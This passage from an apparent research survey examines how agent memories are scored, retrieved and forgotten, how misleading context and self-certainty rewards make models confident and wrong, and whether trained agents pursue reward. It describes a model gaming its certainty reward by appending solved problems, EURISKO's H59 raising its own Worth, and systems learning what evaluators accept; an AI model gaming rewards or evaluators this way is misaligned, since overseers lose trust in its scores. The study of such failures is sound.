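- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
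- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10. The language model gives it when the agent stores the memory, in reply to a prompt that asks for the memory's "likely poignancy". Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. The program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

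Before adding the components, the program rescales each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1 by hand.

Rescaling makes a memory's score depend on what else is in the store. Two days into the simulation, a memory the agent hasn't retrieved since the start has a raw recency of 0.79, which rescaling turns into 0. If similarities range from 0.70 to 0.80, rescaling turns a gap of 0.05 into 0.5. Equal weights therefore don't determine how much each component affects the score.

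When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the agent also writes a few general conclusions, called reflections, and stores them as new memories. Without reflections, an agent named Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes a system for simulating social events that also combines model-rated importance with weighted retrieval.

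### How a decisive fact gets left out

Suppose the parcel robot is on its way to room 412 and its prompt has space for one note. The values below are already rescaled, and all weights are 1.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire alarm went off near room 410 this morning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Room 412 takes parcels at its side door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

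The robot reads the note about the fire alarm and goes to the wrong door. The second note would score highest only if the designer raised the weight on relevance above 3.25. More space in the prompt would also help, until the store held enough recent and vivid notes to fill it.

The gap also tends to grow, because retrieving a note resets its recency and so makes its next retrieval more likely. If the robot makes one delivery a day and retrieves the alarm note every time, that note's raw recency never falls below 0.89, while the side-door note's drops to 0.03 after a month without retrieval. In prioritised replay, by contrast, replaying a transition usually makes another replay less likely, because it tends to reduce the transition's error and therefore its priority.

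Resetting recency is reasonable because recently used information is often needed again soon, but the reset happens whether or not the note helped.

### What each component misses

Similarity mostly measures whether two texts share a topic. Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, point out that a memory can resemble a question without helping to answer it, and that one that looks unrelated can supply the missing cause or date. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jetriever*, give the example of a user who once mentioned a nut allergy and now asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request doesn't mention nuts. In their tests, answering a question about cold medicine required a record of the user's high blood pressure, because some decongestants can be dangerous for people with that condition. An embedding model ranked that record 54th out of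 241.

The importance score in the village prompt measures salience. The model rates memories by poignancy, so a note about a side door would probably get a 1 or a 2, even if many deliveries depended on it. The model also gives the rating before anyone knows what the agent will need, and the program never revises it.

None of the three components measures whether a memory is still true. The recency score depends on the time since a memory was last retrieved, so an obsolete note that the robot uses every day scores as high as one it wrote yesterday.

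### Revising importance after use

*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) updates importance after each answer. A retrieved memory gains importance in proportion to the share of its words that appear in the answer, and memories lower in the ranking gain less. Importance is capped at 1 and never falls, because a memory that has been idle for ten sessions may still matter later.

This creates another loop, since only retrieved memories can earn credit. To counter it, Anand and colleagues add a bonus for memories that the agent has seldom retrieved:

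bonus = 0.05 × √(log(1 + *t*) / (1 + *n*))

Here *t* is the number of questions so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the memory. After 100 questions, a memory the agent has never retrieved gets a bonus of 0.107, and one it has retrieved 20 times gets 0.023.

The test used 1,905 questions about ten long dialogues and measured how much of the relevant evidence appeared in the top five results. Without updating, 58.8% did. Updating alone added 0.42 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Updating with the bonus added 1.13 points, and restricting updates to answers in which the model was confident raised the gain to 1.50 points, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 2.59.

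The bonus therefore seems to help, but the gains are small, and Anand and colleagues didn't directly test the difference between the first two. Word overlap is also a weak test of usefulness, because a memory that misled the model into a wrong answer shares words with that answer and still gets credit. As they acknowledge, the confidence check doesn't catch this when the model is confidently wrong.

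### Checking whether a memory is still valid

Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Memories Are Equal*, tackled outdated records with a system called HiCoMER. It distinguishes team decisions from individual members' notes. When new records arrive, a language model looks for older ones that conflict with them and writes an updated version of each, keeping the original on file. Retrieval then uses

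score = similarity + λ·log σ(validity)

where σ squeezes a learned validity estimate into the range from 0 to 1. The logarithm of such a number is never positive, so with a positive λ the second term only lowers scores. It hardly affects a memory that is clearly valid and heavily penalises one that is not.

GPT-5 created the test data by turning published biomedical papers into imaginary 12-week projects with contradictions planted in the records. In one project, the team decides to drop Compound X because it is toxic, while a lab log still describes preparations for testing it. The table shows results for the lung-injury projects. Decision F1 scores the final answers, and a lower rate of outdated retrieval is better.

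| Method | Outdated retrieval | Team consensus retained | Decision F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 45.8 | 51.9 | 41.7 |
| Most recent records only | 23.8 | 49.1 | 47.0 |
| Score in the style of Park and colleagues | 32.8 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| HiCoMER | 14.2 | 84.9 | 64.6 |

Keeping only recent records avoided many outdated ones but lost more of the team's decisions that were still in force than any other method in the comparison. Removing either the updating or the validity estimate from HiCoMER roughly doubled how often it retrieved outdated records.

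However, the test data suit HiCoMER because the method treats the team's current decision as authoritative, and the planted conflicts follow the same rule. If a real laboratory team made a mistaken decision and a log correctly contradicted it, HiCoMER would give the agent a version of the log revised to agree with the mistake. The test projects for this comparison also came from only five papers.

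### Deciding what to forget

An agent with limited storage also has to delete memories before it knows the next question. In *Learning What to Remember*, Chen and Cheng (2026) scored each turn of a conversation on four factors: emotional intensity, relevance to the current goal, relevance to the user, and reliability. Instead of setting the weights of these factors by hand, they used a random search to find weights that preserved as much evidence as possible. They tested this on 479 chat histories of about 500 turns each, in which the benchmark marks the turns needed to answer a later question. Each deletion rule in the test kept 30% of the turns.

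Chen and Cheng ran the test twice, first with the future question as the goal and then with the topic of the ongoing session. An agent would have only the session topic when deciding what to delete.

| Rule | Evidence kept, question known (%) | Evidence kept, question unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 99.3 | 77.0 |
| Equal weights | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Similarity to the goal only | 97.9 | 28.6 |
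| Recency only | not applicable | 36.8 |
| Random choice | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Similarity drops from nearly perfect to slightly worse than chance. A test that lets a rule see the future question therefore greatly overstates how well the rule chooses what to save, because it mostly measures how well the rule can search.

The second version is fairer, but it still favors the learned rule somewhat. Chen and Cheng fitted the weights on half of the benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half, so the weights could adapt to the kind of question this benchmark asks. Reliability, which in this study meant rating the user's statements above the model's, got the largest weight. That is a good rule if most questions concern what the user said, but perhaps not for an agent that writes code. The weights are also hard to interpret individually. Emotional intensity got the second-largest weight, although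 on its own it kept only 20.1% of the evidence. The study also doesn't show that keeping more evidence led to better answers, because no model answered the questions.

In some settings, the rule for deleting memories hardly affects performance. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave an agent 200 simulated household tasks and space for 50 memories. The agent completed 192 tasks with a learned deletion rule, 190 when it deleted the oldest memory, 192 with unlimited storage, and 182 without memory.

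Reddy then made the store noisy by adding three records of failed attempts at the same task after every real one. The share of useful memories among the top five fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with unlimited storage, and from 15.8% to 3.8% when the oldest records were deleted first. It stayed at about 17% with the learned rule. Unlimited storage retrieved records more similar to the task than any other method did, because the failures shared the task's description. Reddy designed this noise to test features that the learned rule uses, such as whether an attempt succeeded, so the result shows that the rule can work but not how often it is needed. Task success under noise ranged from 94 to 97 out of 100 across the memory methods, too narrow a range to separate them.

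### Scoring memories by predicted usefulness

Li and colleagues' system, Jetriever, replaces similarity with probabilities from a model called Jev. For every stored memory, Jev estimates how likely the memory is to contain information needed for a good answer, including indirectly relevant information. Jetriever then passes the five highest-scoring memories to the model that writes the answer. Jev comes from a language model, so it can draw on general knowledge, such as what goes into a macaron, but it outputs only a probability, not text.

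The test of Jetriever used 125 questions like the one about macarons, each with 241 past exchanges to search. Jetriever ranked the decisive exchange first for 84.8% of the questions. BM25 is a long-established formula that ranks texts by how many of the question's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. It ranked the decisive exchange first for at most 1.6% of the questions, and the embedding model did so for none. With Jetriever's selection, GPT-5-mini took the decisive fact into account in 76.0% of its answers, compared with 84.0% when it received the fact directly and at most 16.0% with any earlier memory system.

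The gap is so large partly because the benchmark, created by Li and some of the same colleagues, uses questions that share no obvious words or topic with the decisive memory. On ordinary questions, simple text matching is hard to beat. Li and colleagues cite published results on a broader benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, where BM25 averaged 41.5% and HippoRAG 2, which organises memories in a graph, averaged 41.6%. The more elaborate systems Mem0, Zep and MIRIX averaged between 21% and 26%. The same model wrote the answers in every case. They also cite work in which searching the raw dialogue beat structured memories in six of seven settings.

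Jetriever also did well on the broader benchmark, but the evidence is weaker. On a random sample of 60 questions, it averaged 55.4% against 44.3% for ReFind, a system that lets a language model run its own BM25 searches. Jetriever did better on 13 questions, worse on 3 and equally well on 44. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

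Li and colleagues attribute Jev's advantage over an ordinary language model to calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Both models placed the decisive exchange in the top 50 for 18 of 20 questions, but Jev ranked it first for 17 and the ordinary model for 8. Calibration alone can't explain this difference, because stretching or shrinking all of a model's probabilities would change its calibration but not its ranking. Jev must also be better at distinguishing the decisive exchange from other memories.

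This approach requires a judgement about every memory for each question. With 241 exchanges, that cost 0.83 US cents per question, and at the same rate 100,000 exchanges would cost about $3.50 per question. Using BM25 to shorten the list first would remove memories this approach is meant to find, such as the record of high blood pressure, which BM25 ranked 178th.

Feng and colleagues reduce the number of memories a language model must score by reusing earlier judgements. Their system retrieves 200 candidates by similarity and has the model score only some of them, eventually 35. It estimates the other scores from patterns in past ones, such as certain memories being relevant to many questions. Answer accuracy was 2.1 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with similarity alone. In the best configurations, it was 2.3 to 2.8 points lower than when the model scored all 200.

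### What builds up in a long-running memory

A memory can also be relevant to a question but wrong to use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and copies details into its reply. The similarity score works as designed here, because the notes closely match the question.

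Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether such failures become more common as ordinary, harmless records accumulate. Counting failures over time doesn't answer this, because the incoming requests change too. On a real Enron mailbox, even an agent with no memory committed more violations as the company neared collapse.

So they loaded an agent with the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and tested it at each stage on the same 40 questions, without storing the questions in its memory. They also ran the same model without memory on each question. They counted a violation as caused by memory if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

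The rate usually rose as the store grew. In the two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, it reached about 30% to 50% for several designs that search widely through old records, including the one from *Generative Agents*. A design that favours recent records mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the interactions preserved most of the upward trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

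These rates don't show how often deployed agents fail. The researchers chose questions that at least one design had failed in a pilot run, although randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only the cases in which memory did harm, and doesn't subtract those in which it turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

The study isolates the effect of accumulating memory, but not that of the retrieval rule, because the eight designs differ in what they store and how they summarise it as well as in how they search it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that wide searching and heavy summarising were associated with higher rates. In their example of harm from summarising, an assistant merges two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, then promises a third employee £20,000. Testing the retrieval rule by itself would require keeping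 the stored records the same and changing only the score that ranks them.

A second experiment suggests that retrieval scores explain only part of the effect. It used agents that keep their memory in plain text files and have no retrieval score. Each agent had earlier written itself a note on how to run a routine task, and following the note exposed passwords. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records, violations increased in all seven combinations of model and software. With 20 tasks per combination, some increases amount to only one or two tasks.

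The fixed questions also allowed a monitor to predict violations from the retrieved records before the model writes anything. The monitor compares the people and details in the question with those in the records, and it caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% at the registrar. Its scores combining precision and recall were 0.69 and 0.57, respectively, which imply that roughly half of its alarms were false.

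## How can a relevance signal make an agent confident and wrong?

A relevance signal can make an agent more certain without making it more accurate. It can give too much weight to a sensor reading, or supply a language model with text that is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Some designers also use a model's certainty to choose which of its own answers it learns from, which can make the model more certain of its mistakes.

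### Giving one reading too much weight

Suppose the parcel robot tracks its position along a corridor, in metres from a door. It expects to be level with the door, with a variance of 1. Its camera then reads a sign that puts it 2 metres past the door. The standard way to combine the two is precision weighting, which weights each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. For a prior with mean *m* and variance *v*, and a reading *y* with noise variance *n*,

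new mean = (*m*/*v* + *y*/*n*) / (1/*v* + 1/*n*)

new variance = 1 / (1/*v* + 1/*n*)

If the camera's noise variance is 4, the reading has a precision of 0.25 and the prior has a precision of 1. The robot's estimate moves to 0.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.89.

Now suppose the designer sets the noise variance to 0.25 to make the robot pay attention to door signs. The robot then estimates that it is 1.6 metres past the door, with a standard deviation of 0.45, although the camera is no better than before. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square error over many such trips.

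| Treatment of the sign | Estimate | Standard deviation the robot reports | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Assumes the true noise variance, 4 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Assumes a noise variance of 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 1.61 |

The robot would have done better to ignore the sign, as it would in this example whenever the assumed noise variance is below 1.5. Its 95% intervals would contain its true position only about 41% of the time.

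More readings reduce the error but not the overconfidence. After 100 independent readings, the typical error is 0.20 metres, but the robot reports 0.05. If all the readings share an error, for instance because the camera points slightly to one side, more readings don't remove it.

This kind of mistake happens only when the assumed precision is higher than the real one. A designer can easily set it too high, because a sign can matter a great deal to the task and still be hard to read accurately. The robot can detect the problem without knowing its true position. Under its assumptions, the readings should scatter around its predictions with a standard deviation of 1.12, but the actual standard deviation is 2.24. A single reading of 2 isn't surprising enough to reveal this, but readings from a few dozen trips would be.

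Overstated precision doesn't always lead to worse actions. The simulated foraging animal survived longer when it overestimated the precision of the sensor for its most urgent need.

### Text on the right topic without the answer

A text can rank highly for relevance and still lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if it makes some answer plausible. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer in the text to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the right answer.

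The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, including difficult cases where the text was closely related to the question but lacked the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Checking whether a known correct answer appeared in the text matched only 81%. They then used Gemini to label three larger question sets. In one set, Musique, where each answer combines facts from several passages, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context.

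Models abstained less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident. These figures alone don't establish that, because retrieval also increased the share of correct answers. When a model declines every question without text, its abstentions may also reflect its instructions as much as its uncertainty.

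Separating the results by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question gives stronger evidence. When the text was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Leading models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance, and in others the model could supply the missing fact itself. Even when the text was sufficient, models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions, so better retrieval alone wouldn't solve the problem. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

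A rule that abstains whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is right, using a logistic regression that predicts errors. The designer sets a threshold on this prediction, and a stricter threshold gives fewer answers but higher accuracy. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On the question set HotpotQA, the gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions.

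The label added nothing for Gemma on Musique. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy there (18.4%), which let its own estimate predict most of the errors. Another reason may be that this method uses a cheaper labeller, which reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient only if a single piece is. It would miss an answer whose supporting facts are in different pieces, which could easily happen on Musique.

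### Text that supports a false answer

A text can also be sufficient and wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and each came with five passages in one of four conditions:

- Supportive: all five passages contained the information needed, with repeats where too few existed.
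- Degraded: three passages were supportive and two were on topic but lacked the answer.
- Missing: all five were on topic but lacked the answer.
- Misleading: one supportive passage had a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four lacked the answer.

In one misleading passage, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's and left the rest of Lynn's biography unchanged. The editing program could make a suitable replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

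When Setiawan told the models to abstain if the text was insufficient, they answered about 79% of the questions in both the supportive and degraded conditions. In the missing condition, no model answered more than 1% of either question set. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct.

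Setiawan then compared this instruction with four alternatives. The last two in the table have the model answer again from memory, without seeing any text. One withholds the original answer if the two answers disagree. The other uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both keep the original answer if the model isn't confident in its answer from memory.

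| Instruction or check | Questions answered with misleading text (%) | Questions answered with supportive text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the text | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 14.0 | 54.7 |

Reasoning first made little difference, because the misleading text does contain enough information for an answer and would also count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. Comparing the two answers cut responses to misleading text by 68%, but it also cut responses to supportive text by 58%, so much of the model's apparent caution is a general reluctance to answer. The passage check did better, cutting responses to misleading text by 66% and to supportive text by 31%. It still failed when the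 model's memory and the planted text contained the same wrong answer.

It is debatable whether answering from the misleading passage is a failure of the model. The first three instructions tell the model to use only the supplied text, so a model that repeats the planted name is following them. It also usually can't detect the substitution, since the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any text. The result is therefore better evidence of the limits of a single source than of poor reasoning.

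The models abstained more often on HotpotQA, where replacing one name can break a chain of facts across passages. Setiawan reviewed 200 edited passages and found that 13% contained a replacement of the wrong kind, which could have let the models notice that some of them had been edited.

When the text doesn't contain the answer, the model makes an error if it answers anyway and neither its memory nor a guess supplies the correct answer. When the text contains a false answer, the model repeats it only if it has no independent evidence against the text or disregards that evidence. A sufficiency check, which tests whether the text contains enough information to answer the question, can help only when the answer is missing.

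### Rewarding a model for being certain

The training method Intuitor uses certainty to choose which of a model's own answers to reinforce. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues use it in place of a reward for correct answers. The reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For an answer of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

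self-certainty = −(1/(*n*·*V*)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(*V* · *p*ₜ(*j*))

where *p*ₜ(*j*) is the probability the model gives to token *j* at position *t*. In a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 0.25 for each has a self-certainty of 0. Giving one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each raises it to 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01 raise it to 2.08. The score is the same whichever token is the favourite, so a confident mistake earns as much as a confident correct answer.

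Intuitor samples several answers to a problem, scores each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Zhao and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, and compared the result with models trained on known answers or on the most common answer in each group. The first two columns below show results on mathematics tests, and the last two show results on programming tests.

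| Training reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty produced most of the improvement in mathematics that training on known answers did, and more improvement in programming. Some of this probably came from learning the required response format. A smaller model in the same study rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. In one printed programming example, the model trained on known answers returned the blank code template.

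Zhao and colleagues also tried optimising self-certainty directly as a loss, instead of using it to rank sampled answers as Intuitor does. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. A likely reason is that the direct loss can sharpen the model's predictions for any text, while Intuitor can only make some sampled answers more likely than others.

When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. This raised its average certainty, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy fell sharply. This didn't happen when the model being trained scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that letting the scorer change with the model prevents such exploitation.

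Later results cast doubt on that conclusion. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Zhao and colleagues had seen stable results over two passes through their data, but with a different model, and they also report that the method is sensitive to the learning rate. A changing scorer therefore seems to delay the problem under some settings but doesn't rule it out.

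### Five rewards and three kinds of collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that don't require known answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
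| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Answers became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Answers became repetitive |

The last three patterns follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so the probability reward favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on length, but a model can then raise its score by padding its answer with predictable phrases. Zhao and colleagues also found that such rewards led to very short, overlong or repetitive answers.

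Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, and neither collapsed during one pass through the data. Majority voting at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on known answers. But even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses as sharpening, in which training makes the answers a model already prefers more likely. For majority voting, suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability *p*. One round of training can raise this to at most

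*p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% could reach 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 if each round increases it and the most common answer never changes. The proof applies equally to right and wrong answers.

The effect of sharpening on accuracy depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose it is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the model answers correctly 60% of the time on those 70 and 30% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is then 51%. Complete sharpening, which makes the model always give its most likely answer, raises this to 70%. If the most likely answer is right on only 30 problems and the 60% and 30% rates still hold, complete sharpening lowers accuracy from 39% to 30%.

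However, sharpening alone can't explain a fall in accuracy to nearly zero. If the model's favourite answers never changed, its accuracy on the training problems would level off at the share of those favourites that were right. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, the model must also replace right favourites with wrong ones, which the proof assumes doesn't happen.

The amount of training data may help explain this collapse. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse in three runs, while training on 512 always did, with the same number of updates. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set mostly changes the model's responses to those problems, whereas training on a large set changes its behaviour more broadly. In another test, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became more likely to give those wrong answers but still improved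 on two other mathematics benchmarks, so it must have learned something other than the answers, perhaps a more reliable way of setting out its solutions.

### Requiring certainty throughout an answer

Lu and colleagues tried to keep self-certainty useful as a reward for longer. Average self-certainty can be high because a model is extremely certain of a few words, even if it is unsure of others. In one example, an Intuitor-trained model had to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284/2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list, then checked the list repeatedly. Its average self-certainty was 101.60, up from 93.74 at an earlier, more accurate stage of training.

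The Selective Internal Feedback method sorts the tokens in each answer by certainty and computes an average for each of ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. The method excludes short answers and skips a problem if all the remaining answers get the same reward.

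The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. Lu and colleagues used the stage of training with the best validation result for Intuitor and the final stage for their own method, which favours Intuitor.

| Model | Before training (%) | Intuitor, best stage (%) | Selective feedback, final stage (%) | Known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 26.17 | 27.55 |
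| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 39.19 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 45.29 | 43.81 |

The new method also lost less accuracy in long runs. From the middle to the end of training, its accuracy on sampled answers fell from 75.20% to 71.09%, while Intuitor's fell from 68.55% to 24.61%. Simpler changes, such as randomly discarding answers, didn't prevent the decline. Another, giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain answers in each group, led to a final accuracy of 6.14%.

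It is less clear that the method works by identifying correct answers. Near the start of training, the answers it kept were 4.72 percentage points more accurate than the full set, but by the end the difference fell to 2.18 points. Some of the benefit may come from making the reward harder to raise with a few very predictable words. The experiments covered only small models on mathematics and science, so they don't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

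### When confidence carries information

Supporters of certainty rewards can reply that a model's confidence is informative where the model is already mostly right. Zhao and colleagues found that correct answers on MATH500 had significantly higher self-certainty than wrong ones, even after training. They also acknowledge that the method assumes the model has enough prior knowledge. When they applied it to a Llama base model that solved almost none of the training problems, accuracy stayed near zero.

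Comparisons by He and colleagues support this condition. They measured reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those a designer would give using known answers. With majority voting, reward accuracy stayed above 80% for a Qwen-based model that had already learned to reason from worked solutions, but fell almost to zero within 200 steps for a related base model without that preparation. The two models differ in more than how often their most common answers were right, but the result fits the sharpening account.

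Certainty can also be useful as feedback for a limited period. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for one pass on self-certainty and then for another on known answers. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for a model trained on known answers for both passes. Averaging the two kinds of feedback at every step didn't help. In a study by He and colleagues, training a model directly on a test of 40 problems without showing it the answers also produced lasting gains.

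In these uses, the designer still has to work out when to stop. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. He and colleagues propose using the step at which majority-vote training collapses to judge whether a model is suitable for ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this requires no known answers, but they define collapse as reward accuracy dropping below 1%, which can't be measured without known answers. A designer who had none would see the reward rising and might notice the trouble only when the model's answers became repetitive or changed sharply in length.

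## Does the agent come to pursue the signal itself?

Training can make an agent behave as if it were pursuing the signal even if it doesn't represent the signal at all. This could explain why a language model's certainty climbs during training, or why an agent keeps circling a landmark. Even EURISKO's H59, which raised its own Worth, could have come from a single lucky mutation.

Suppose a beacon at the entrance to the right corridor gives the parcel robot its bonus. After training, the robot reliably passes the beacon and delivers the parcel. This could have happened in three ways:

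- The robot pursues the delivery. The bonus helped it learn the route sooner and no longer matters.
- The robot has a habit. Training made it turn towards the beacon's usual spot, which happens to earn the bonus, but nothing in the robot predicts the bonus.
- The robot pursues the bonus. It represents what triggers the bonus and chooses actions because they will trigger it.

To find out whether the robot pursues the signal itself, the designer has to change how the signal relates to the task. The robot has to know about the change, and the designer has to freeze its network so that it can't learn new behaviour during the test.

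| Notice given to the robot | If it pursues the delivery | If it has a habit | If it pursues the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beacon is off | Takes the shortest route to the room | Still passes the beacon | Stops going to the beacon |
| The beacon is now in a cupboard | Takes the shortest route to the room | Goes to the old spot | Goes to the cupboard |

Without the freeze, the robot would eventually drop any detour that was no longer rewarded, whatever had caused the detour. The notice is also needed, because a robot that pursues the bonus would otherwise go to the old spot, just as a habitual one would.

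### Does reward set a goal or only shape behaviour?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misread what reward does. Many training methods use some version of this update:

change in θ = η · (*r* − *b*) · ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, η for the step size, *r* for the reward and *b* for a baseline such as the average reward. If a trip earns more than the average, the update makes the actions taken on it more likely. The policy π chooses an action from the state *s* alone, so the reward affects how the network changes but needn't be one of its inputs.

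In Turner's example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever parts of the network led the agent to recognise the trash, go to it and put it away. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent. He concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily", and that reward isn't a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is. A designer therefore can't read a trained agent's values off the reward.

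The argument is strongest for a network that has finished training, because disconnecting its reward leaves its behaviour unchanged. It also explains why a high reward is poor evidence that an agent pursues reward. If the beacon always stands at the right corridor, "go to the right corridor" and "go where the bonus is" produce the same actions and earn the same reward, but this means the reward doesn't select against the second rule either. If a network already predicts what earns reward and acts on that prediction, the update strengthens that behaviour too. The update rule alone therefore doesn't establish that agents won't pursue reward.

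One reply is that, even if Turner's account of the network is right, developers steadily select for getting reward, because they keep the algorithms and settings that produce high-reward systems and discard the others. Good habits can survive this selection as well as reward-seeking can. But when the scoring rule varies between tasks, habits are less useful, and a system that works out what each evaluator accepts would have an advantage.

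*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's claim, cites another objection, the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a planner that predicts the reward for each possible course of action and picks the one with the highest. Changing its reward function can change its next move without any retraining. Language models are harder to classify because training updates their parameters in the way Turner describes, but they can also reason about the evaluator in words.

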